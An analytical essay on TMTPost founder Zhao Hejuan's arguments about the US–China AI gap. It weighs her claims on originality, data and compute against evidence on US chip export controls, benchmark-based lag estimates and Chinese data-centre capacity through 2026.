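# Zhao Hejuan on US–China technology competition, chips and export controls

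## Who Zhao Hejuan is and which chip controls she is responding to

Zhao Hejuan (赵何娟), also known in English as Jany Hejuan Zhao, is a Chinese journalist and entrepreneur. She founded the technology news group TMTPost (钛媒体) and is its chairperson and chief executive. In 2023 she warned Chinese readers that the United States was widening its lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2024 she said that a shortage of advanced chips explained only part of the gap. The shortage is largely due to US export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for such sales. The controls have covered the best AI chips since October 2022, and Washington has changed which chips are restricted several times.

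Her background is in business reporting. Columbia Global Centers' short biography, *Hejuan Zhao*, lists the well-known Chinese business outlets Caixin, Caijing and China Business News as former employers. She was a visiting scholar at Columbia University in 2011–12. She also wrote *The Invisible Thief*, an exposé of inside dealings at China's telecom companies during the mobile internet boom. The World Economic Forum's biography, *Zhao Hejuan*, shares much of the same wording, so both texts probably came from her office, and their description of TMTPost as "leading" is most likely the company's view of itself.

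TMT is investors' shorthand for technology, media and telecoms. TMTPost publishes news on those industries and sells financial data, and a sister outlet, ChainDD, does the same for blockchain. The biographies describe TMTPost's audience as "decision-makers" interested in start-ups and listed companies. In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field*, Zhao (2023) mentions readers who kept asking her newsroom whether a report about some American technology was true, or why a certain US stock had jumped. This suggests that at least some of them come to TMTPost to find out what is happening in America.

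Her newest venture is NextFin.AI, which she launched in September 2025 at the NEX-T Summit at Stanford University. She billed it as the world's first AI agent platform for financial news and data, on which each user assembles a personal team of software "reporters" and "analysts". The two-day summit drew more than 400 people, and John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company Alphabet, was one of the speakers. The hosts included TMTPost and Barron's China, of which Zhao is also the publisher, according to zhangxinyue's (2025) report *Innovation and Responsibility Must Move Forward Together, Says NextFin CEO* on TMTPost's English site.

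All of this gives her a stake in the questions she comments on. She sells AI products, and her fullest statement on the US–China gap, the May 2024 speech that TMTPost printed as Zhao (2024), in *TMTPost CEO*, ends with a plug for a new TMTPost information service on AI. She disclosed this interest, telling the audience that she both reports on AI and uses it in her own business. She also runs conferences in both countries. Her T-EDGE conference of 6–8 December 2026 took place in Silicon Valley and Beijing at the same time, according to TMTPost's *赵何娟：泡沫被视为硅谷常态，Physical AI和生物制药被认为是下个万亿级方向* (2026). Such a business depends on exchange between the two countries and would suffer from decoupling, the separation of the American and Chinese technology sectors in trade, investment, research and talent. She therefore earns money from the openness she argues for, though she may well be right to argue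 for it.

Online news outlets in China need a state licence, and the Cyberspace Administration of China polices what they publish. The main menu of TMTPost's Chinese site links to a page on Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), the regulator's recurring campaigns to clean up the internet, and advertises services for government clients. A publisher in that position has little room to attack Beijing's technology policy directly, so we can infer little about Zhao's view of the government from her relative silence about it. Her targets are mostly complacent Chinese experts, founders and investors, whom she criticises sharply enough that in 2023 she expected abuse for it.

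### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia is the main US supplier. AI developers want large numbers of these chips to train their models. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and software measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the next one. This repeats across trillions of words. Nearly all of the work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications can run at the same time. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units therefore finishes them much faster than an ordinary processor with a few fast ones.

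One chip is still far from enough to train a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. (Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation available for training and running models.) The largest data centre at the time, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, held the equivalent of about 275,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A job that occupied all of Colossus for three months would take a single H200 nearly 70,000 years. The chips in such a cluster also have to exchange results constantly, so fast connections and memory matter as well as raw speed.

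Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less calculation per answer than training does and depends more on memory. But the load grows with the number of users. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can download it, but serving it to a whole country also takes a great many chips. This difference between training and inference explains some of the odder products Nvidia has designed for China.

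### The US rules, 2022 to 2026

Chinese anxiety about depending on American technology predates the AI controls. In 2018 and 2019 Washington sanctioned the Chinese technology companies ZTE and then Huawei, cutting off their access to US technology overnight. The newsletter The Asymmetric traces the Chinese preoccupation with "chokepoints" to these sanctions. The Chinese term, 卡脖子 (literally "gripping the neck"), refers to dependence on a foreign technology that can be cut off. Beijing's remedy is self-reliance, the policy of replacing foreign chips, tools and software with domestic ones.

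In **October 2022**, the US government banned the export to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product, and restricted exports of the machines that make advanced chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from the summer of 2025, calls this approach "freeze-in-place". The permitted level stays fixed while American chips improve, so China should fall further behind each year.

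After the first rules, Nvidia made slightly slowed-down chips for Chinese customers. In October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened the limits to stop those too. Nvidia responded with the H20. It had much less raw processing power, which made it a poor choice for training large models, but its better memory made it very good at inference. It was legal to sell in China for over a year.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125% and sent Nvidia a letter restricting the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later the company said it had assurances that it would get its licences. Officials then said the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent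 had told the Senate that there would be no such trade. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, meant to hold back China's chip industry for good, from "transactional" ones that Washington can trade away. It puts the controls on chipmaking machines in the first group, but after July 2025 it was hard to know which group the controls on the chips themselves belonged in.

On 8 December 2025, Trump's administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. This was a much bigger step than allowing H20 sales. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best, but McGuire calculates that it has over six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum under the existing thresholds. The decision fits what Rhodium Group had described as a "sliding scale", in which the US raises its limit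 as Huawei's chips improve so that Chinese buyers stay with American suppliers. McGuire, who wants the controls kept, disputes that Huawei poses a threat that would justify loosening them, because by his figures it is falling further behind Nvidia.

**January 2026.** The Commerce Department formally approved the sales on 13 January and attached conditions. Li and Li (2026), in *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态 ,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*, list them for readers of the Chinese newspaper Global Times:

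- An outside laboratory must test the chips before they go to China.
- Chinese customers may receive no more than half the volume that US customers buy.
- Nvidia must show that there are enough H200s in the United States.
- Buyers must prove that they have adequate security and may not put the chips to military use.

Jay Goldberg, an American analyst cited in the article, thought the cap would be hard to enforce. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University saw the whole package as a rebalancing, made because Washington had noticed that a full blockade was pushing China to improve its own GPUs faster. Whether Beijing would let its companies buy the H200 was a separate matter.

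Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against the practice. McGuire had noted in 2025 that US rules allowed Chinese firms to use American AI chips through the cloud, so long as they did not own and operate them. The announcement of the new rule, dated 15 November (BIS, 2026), gives its aim as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, it also acknowledges that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The text went on public display on 16 November and took effect on 19 November.

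The rule has two main parts. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them, which is tiny compared with Colossus. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that networked sites can count as one data centre, and that the requirement also applies when an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers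 have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that the chips will be passed on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the five-country requirement if they submit monthly reports, and that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are also exempt. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

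There may be no further chip restrictions for a while. Bessent told CNBC shortly afterwards that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Given what happened with the H20, a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on that in its planning.

### What Zhao has said, and when

Zhao's two long texts both predate the H20 ban, the H200 sales and the licences for third countries. The February 2023 essay came out four months after the first controls, and she gave the May 2024 speech, to fellow alumni of the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, seven months after the second round. She names no American rule in either text. She takes it as given that chips are hard to get, and argues with other Chinese people about what follows from that.

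Her later statements are much shorter. At Stanford in 2025 she spoke in general terms about whether AI would widen inequality. On 7 December 2026 she joined the Beijing half of T-EDGE remotely and passed on what she had heard in Silicon Valley, including the idea that America is stronger at the technical frontier and China at getting people to use AI. TMTPost's summary does not mention export controls or make clear whether that comparison is her own view or her guests'. She has probably written or said more in Chinese, since she has run a Chinese-language newsroom for over a decade.

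TMTPost edited the English text of the speech for length, and the translation looks wrong in places. For example, in a passage entirely about Chinese weaknesses, Zhao refers to "the bottleneck faced by the US", where she must have meant "us".

Other people write most of what TMTPost, her outlet, publishes on chips and AI, and they do not always agree with her. In the speech she said that China's shortfall in top AI researchers may have grown since 2022. A year later TMTPost ran a news story headlined *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025).

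## How far behind the United States China is

In her May 2024 speech, Zhao described five misconceptions about China's attempt to catch up in AI, three of which concern the size of the gap. Many people in China put the gap at one to two years because Chinese firms had needed about that long to match each new OpenAI model. Zhao argued that this estimate overstates China's capability, since matching a model someone else has released is much easier than inventing it. Chinese labs are still following American ones, though much faster than she expected.

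### Copying and originating

Her argument has three steps:

1. Chinese firms built models comparable to GPT-3 and GPT-4 soon after OpenAI released them.
2. They managed this mainly because American companies had published so much of their research.
3. The delay therefore depends on when American companies bring out new models, and says little about what Chinese firms could have invented themselves.

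Zhao describes the usual figures for China's lag as "generational innovation timescales, not capability gaps". She had already seen copies appear quickly, noting in her essay the year before that developers had put an unprecedented number of ChatGPT-style chatbots on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of ChatGPT's release.

The second step of Zhao's argument is the weak one. Google openly published the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all language models, and by Zhao's account OpenAI also worked openly until GPT-3 and became secretive afterwards. If so, OpenAI's publications can't explain how Chinese firms matched GPT-4. Releasing a model still helps rivals even when its design is secret, because it shows that a certain level of performance is possible and they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Zhao's argument works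 better if we replace "published" with "released".

In a 2024 speech, Zhao said that China might not manage to build something like GPT-5, then unreleased, within a decade, but might need only two to three years once OpenAI had released it. In a passage on chips, data and models, she also said ten years was too short to build up the missing capabilities properly. Both remarks were about how long China would need to become able to do this work on its own. TMTPost's headline for the speech, "China Lags Behind U.S. by 10 Years in AI Race", misrepresents them as a claim about China's current position. A ten-year lag would have put China at the level of 2014, before the Transformer existed.

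### Papers, researchers and open models

Zhao relies mostly on two statistics to argue that China is weak at original work. China publishes more AI papers than any other country, but she said it trailed the United States, Germany, Canada and Britain in top-tier or highly cited papers. In 2022 it had roughly the second-largest number of top-tier AI researchers, but only about a fifth as many as the United States.

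The claim about papers is out of date. *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reports that China accounts for 41% of top papers in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical survey of AI. At most one country could have a larger share. Papers take time to collect citations, so the claim may already have been doubtful in 2024.

The figure for researchers is harder to judge. Zhao named no source, and the published speech does not define "top-tier". The definition matters because the ratio for the best few hundred people in a field can be very different from the ratio for the best ten thousand. Her suggestion that the gap had widened by 2024 was a guess. Qiu Bing's essay *同题异解* (2026) has more recent figures: about 38% of the world's top AI researchers in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, and about 59% worked for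 American institutions. These figures don't show how many work in China, so they can't confirm the one-fifth, but they are consistent with Zhao's remark that Silicon Valley recruits heavily from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

Because she valued originality, Zhao also had little patience with the debate then going on among Chinese entrepreneurs over whether closed or open models were better. She compared them to Apple's iOS and Google's Android, which both have their uses. Closed models performed significantly better, and keeping its models closed could help a company like OpenAI concentrate money and effort on reaching artificial general intelligence. Open models suited widespread use and quick improvement by many people. She was bothered instead by the "hundred-model battle", the rush of Chinese companies to release their own language models. She said she would not mind how many there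 were if each contained some new idea. But China had little need for most of them if they were low-level imitations, and publishing an imitation's parameters does not make it original.

Zhao was right that closed models were ahead, and they still are, but Chinese labs now lead among open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the two countries' best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and found Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo. This lead is less significant than it sounds because the leading American labs don't release the weights of their best models.

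### What happened with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 登場*, 2025). If China is two to three years behind, as Zhao says, the first comparable Chinese model would appear between August 2027 and August 2028.

It came much sooner. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, and Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scores 150.2. So a Chinese model matched GPT-5 within eight and a half months of its release. The margins of error are several points wide, so the exact date doesn't mean much. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got nearly the same result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old.

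Zhao's forecast was therefore about three to four times too long. Part of the reason is that she expected GPT-5 to be a single large leap, as GPT-4 had been, but OpenAI released a series of smaller improvements. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scores 147. Chinese firms had seen most of the improvement before GPT-5 appeared, and by July 2025 Alibaba had a model that scored 146.

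Nobody can test the other half of the forecast, that China might have needed a decade if it had never seen GPT-5.

### Estimates of the gap in 2026

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for any one model vary widely. DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical paper on V4 that the model trails the frontier by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI thought the benchmark results DeepSeek chose to publish made the gap look closer to two months, but measured a gap of eight months with its own tests. Estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, vary similarly. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured the gap on two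 indexes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, and Raschka used a third.

| Model | Yardstick | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own judgement | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 |
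| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index, preliminary score (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. DeepSeek V4 is nearly level with the best American models at competition mathematics, where public practice material is plentiful. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models in general were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda, which is a reasonable worry about a US government body. But CAISI committed itself to its list of tests in advance, and the 17-benchmark analysis also found a wider gap on private tests.

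Zhao complained that people measured the gap in time rather than capability. CAISI's method measures capability directly. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800, so GPT-5.5 has about twelve times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time, a difference that "eight months" hardly conveys.

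Raschka's figures also support her complaint. He counts back from the date a model's weights became public to the first day a closed model had an equal or better score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it was 64 days behind, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on 1 September. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed. The next strong Chinese release will cut the number again, which is presumably what Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) means by a gap that "resets every release cycle". Raschka's comparison leaves out Chinese models with unpublished weights and unreleased American models.

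All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. scaling01 also estimated how long China would need to reach the current American level, and got a longer figure. Chinese models were forecast to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched to a limited group in April 2026, around March 2027, 11 months later. That forecast now looks too long, which would be an error in the same direction as Zhao's. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 in November, and scaling01 had put that model's predecessor, Fable 5, almost level with Mythos Preview. This isn't proof, because the indexes differ.

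### Whether Chinese labs can originate

DeepSeek is the obvious test of Zhao's deeper claim. In January 2025, eight months after the speech, it released R1, an open-weight "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Falls Short of Shaking the De Facto U.S.-China AI Landscape*, by another writer, argues that the company had found a new path by fully automating the training of such models. The model attempts a maths problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out solutions for the model to imitate. The article compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Google program that learned Go without studying human games.

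The writer calls it the third most important contribution since ChatGPT and says it cut the cost of reasoning about a hundredfold. But he credits most of the past decade's breakthroughs to the United States and only about 5% to DeepSeek. That percentage is a personal impression, and his American list includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, which came from the University of Toronto. Still, his account seems fair on the main point, since DeepSeek invented a cheaper way to do something that OpenAI had shown to be possible four months earlier. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* adds that R1 did not fully catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that open models still had not done so 11 months after OpenAI's appeared.

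So within months of Zhao's speech, Chinese labs had gone beyond the low-level imitation she complained about. But she could reply that following quickly doesn't refute a claim about who originates new ideas. A fair amount of evidence supports this reply. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier because labs behind the frontier can see which direction to take, and notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese labs, though how much these help is unclear. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

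Many Chinese insiders seem to agree with her. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a January 2026 summit in Beijing where researchers and executives from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke. Industry leaders there put China's chance of taking the lead at 20% or less, according to Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026). Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong thinks China is better at going from "1 to 10" than from "0 to 1", but that resilience may matter more than breakthroughs in a contest with the United States, according to Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question*. In *中美AI差距仍在扩大，但这是一场中国不能出局的淘汰赛* (2026), he argued that the overall gap was still widening even as model scores converged.

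Zhao's view needs a test, because it would be too easy to defend if every Chinese success counted as more following. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes one: a Chinese lab overtakes the Americans on a major leaderboard or makes a significant research breakthrough. The leaderboard test is rather weak. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat every American model at designing web pages in July 2026, but this didn't show that Moonshot had invented anything. Much better evidence would be a Chinese lab reaching a new capability first and American labs needing months to copy it, or American labs building their next generation of models on a Chinese design, as everyone built on the Transformer.

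There may also be a more direct test. In the summer of 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models. If that continues and Chinese labs far surpass the best American model they can access, they will have done what Zhao thought might take a decade.

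## Whether a shortage of chips is the main obstacle

The third misconception Zhao describes in her 2024 speech is that China would catch up with the United States if it had enough chips. She says Chinese AI has three constraints: computing power, the ability to invent new underlying models, and data. She calls the last two "equally critical".

It is easy to confuse three different claims here:

1. Chips are not a constraint.
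2. Chips are not the only constraint.
3. Chips are not the largest constraint.

Zhao rejects the first claim, since she says that computing power is a bottleneck. The second is her main point. She makes only part of the third. She calls it a misconception that compute is the "main obstacle", and so denies that it matters more than models and data, but she ranks the three equally and never says that compute matters less.

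Zhao agrees that China is short of chips, so evidence of a shortage does not rebut her argument. Her critics need to show that chips matter more than the other two constraints, or that the chip shortage is causing them.

### Her case on data

Zhao says that much of China's data is irrelevant or inaccessible, although many people assume that a country with so many consumers and companies must be rich in data. For example, a scientist who advises China's meteorological administration told her that almost all of its data was useless because nobody had organised the historical records into a form that computers could work with. She also says that China has no mature data market, and she considers the data market the most important part of America's AI ecosystem.

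The weather story is one unnamed adviser's opinion, but Chinese academics have made a similar complaint. Li, Feng and Huang (2025) find in *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models* that China's collections of training text fall short in both quantity and quality, and they propose a national platform to supply more.

Zhao says China has less than 1% of the global data market. She gives no source and doesn't say whether she means money spent on data, the amount of data or the share of text in Chinese, so the figure can't be checked and is best treated as an impression. A small data market also needn't mean a shortage of text for training language models, because developers take much of that text from the public web.

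Her last point is that most of the world's useful data is in English, and she asks how China can build competitive models if it can't use that data well. But Chinese developers do use English data. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January 2026 summit in Beijing that his team had focused on Chinese and English in 2023. Qwen3 handles 119 languages and dialects. When Korean friends told Lin that an earlier model understood no Korean, he found the problem very simple to fix, according to ChinaTalk's transcript. Zhao's point about the weather records is stronger, because developers can't download records that nobody has put in order.

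### "Brute force" and the Cisco comparison

The fifth misconception Zhao lists is that AI will soon take off across Chinese industry. While explaining why it won't, she makes two remarks that are hard to reconcile with what she says about the third. She says that large models depend on "brute force", meaning vast amounts of data, computing power and energy, and that computing power is a bottleneck for the whole world, including OpenAI. She doesn't include originality in that list. If brute force is what makes models good, the country with the most chips should be ahead, and China's lack of new ideas should matter less than she claims.

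She could reply that a worldwide shortage slows everyone down and doesn't explain why one country is behind another. That would work if the shortage affected both countries about equally, but it doesn't. China has plenty of energy, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe as its one advantage over America. Whether it is short of data is debatable. Of the three things on Zhao's list, China is most clearly behind in chips.

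Zhao expected slow adoption because the AI industry was still building its infrastructure in 2024. She compares Nvidia to Cisco, which made the equipment that early internet traffic ran on. Many of today's internet companies didn't exist when Cisco dominated the market. They appeared after networks had improved, with mobile phones going from 2G to 4G. (She also says that Cisco's shares once rose 60 times in a year, but their enormous rise in the 1990s took several years.) Zhao uses the comparison to explain why she thought it was too early for China to benefit from its huge market and its skill at building applications, whereas others often use it to warn of a stock market bubble.

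Zhao gives two more reasons. A tool that works 89% of the time won't spread quickly in an industry that needs 90%. And each new generation of large models wipes out many of the start-ups built on the previous one. The founder of Pika, an AI video company, told Zhao that she worried more about OpenAI than about Pika's direct rival, Runway.

Zhao's caution seems justified for most industries. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people. At the Beijing summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that many AI products for businesses still come from the United States, where customers are more willing to pay.

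Programming was an exception. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, restricted sales of its coding subscription because the number of users had grown faster than its computing power, according to *算力资源紧张,国产AI如何补上"关键一环"* (Cui, 2026), a Science and Technology Daily report. The comparison with Cisco also fails here, because Chinese internet companies could buy Cisco's equipment, whereas Washington limits how many of Nvidia's chips reach China. AI infrastructure could therefore mature elsewhere before it does in China.

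### How short of chips China is

Chinese developers say openly that they are short of computing power. Lin told the summit that the US might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. Executives there named limited computing capacity and US export controls as key hurdles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The head of Enflame told Cui that computing power was short everywhere but especially in China, though Enflame sells Chinese AI chips and benefits from that message.

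Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, put it differently. He warned that the gap with America might be widening, but he pointed to weaker research in Chinese company labs and to the strong American models that remain closed. This is closer to Zhao's view, though he said it in the same month that Zhipu was rationing its product for lack of compute.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was blunter in a July 2024 interview, two months after Zhao's speech. He said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

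Lin made the estimate offhand. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, attributes about 75% of their total performance to the United States and 15% to China, only a fivefold difference. But those figures are from early 2025, and American companies have since built much larger sites.

The most detailed evidence concerns one Chinese site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment and calculated how much heat it could remove, which shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Their evidence for which buildings were running included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears that moving fans left in the images. They used Huawei's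 sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

Cottier and Bye concluded that Horinger was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C performs about 0.76 times as well as an Nvidia H100, the predecessor of the H200. The whole site therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Horinger is large by Chinese standards, as Cottier and Bye looked at other major Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed it.

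Horinger will probably fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, Horinger will have 2–3% of the largest site's capacity in early 2028.

A single site can't show how much computing power a whole country has. But Colossus 2 alone has more than all the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, and about as much as China rents abroad:

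| Source of computing power | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 (calculated from Cottier and Bye) | about 690,000 |
| Foreign cloud computing rented by China in 2026 (Avdeev) | about 1 million |
| Colossus 2 (calculated from Cottier and Bye) | about 1.1 million |

The estimate for rented computing comes from the South China Morning Post, as cited by Avdeev (2026) in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If it is roughly right, Chinese companies were renting more computing power abroad than all the 910Cs Huawei had sold could provide. In October 2026, the Post forecast that the rented amount would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027. That forecast is now doubtful because a new US rule on overseas data centres followed a few weeks later.

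Huawei can't easily make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip and find that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. McGuire claims that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output, which implies a starting gap of more than 200-fold. Estimates this far apart can't both be good measures of the same thing, but neither gives any reason to expect Huawei to catch up soon.

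Memory is the immediate problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable supplies of this memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack a chip's circuits vertically, since it can't make them as small as its rivals can, but the first Ascend chip built this way isn't due until 2030.

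### Whether the chip shortage causes the other two

Zhao treats compute, innovation and data as separate problems. The best argument against this view is that a lack of compute causes much of the trouble with innovation and data.

Lin gave the clearest evidence that a shortage of chips limits innovation. He said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of their computing power into research for the next generation of models, while Alibaba uses most of its own just to meet its existing commitments. New ideas in AI usually need experiments that use a lot of computing power, and many of them fail. A lab with no computing power to spare for failures will tend to copy what has already worked, which is the behaviour Zhao complains about. She blames a lack of originality, but some of the copying may be a sensible response to having too few chips.

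Something similar is happening with data. Developers increasingly train models on the models' own attempts at problems, as DeepSeek did with R1, as well as on human-written text. Tang Jie told the summit that Zhipu had collected a large number of programming environments in which its model could practise and have its work checked. Somebody has to build these environments, but then a lab with more computing power can produce more training data. This kind of training makes China's shortage of chips a bigger obstacle and its lack of a data market a smaller one.

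This wasn't obvious in May 2024, when most discussion of training data was about text, so Zhao can hardly be blamed for not predicting it. But it makes her equal ranking of the three harder to defend now.

DeepSeek's experience suggests that the shortage has also caused delays. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its service on Western hardware. McGuire estimates that if America sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and that this would help its labs close the gap. His argument for export controls only makes sense if a lack of chips is holding Chinese labs back.

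Zhao's own outlet, TMTPost, has also published this view. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题*, a contributed article, argues that a shortage of high-end computing power is holding back Chinese models.

### What more chips wouldn't fix

The best evidence for Zhao's view is how close Chinese models have come to American ones with so little computing power. If Lin is right that America has at least ten times as much, and computing power were nearly all that mattered, Chinese models would probably be much further behind than the seven months Epoch AI has measured on average.

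Some of the credit belongs to American technology, though. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, a personal newsletter, Parekh (2026) lists three things Chinese companies relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and distillation from American models. Washington and the American labs acted against all three in November 2026. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Chinese models may now fall up to nine months behind.

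A gap of nine months would be only slightly worse than the average so far. Even a much wider gap wouldn't settle the argument, because China is losing access to chips and to American models' answers at the same time. A better test would be if Chinese companies could buy large numbers of H200s while American labs kept blocking them from copying their models' answers. If the gap then closed quickly, Zhao would have underrated chips.

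She is also right that having chips doesn't mean using them well. Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said that most Chinese clusters of 10,000 GPUs were inefficient, according to TMTPost's *China's Large AI Models Likely to Lead the World*. Software is part of the problem with Chinese chips, and more factories alone wouldn't fix it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programs that developers need to use these chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

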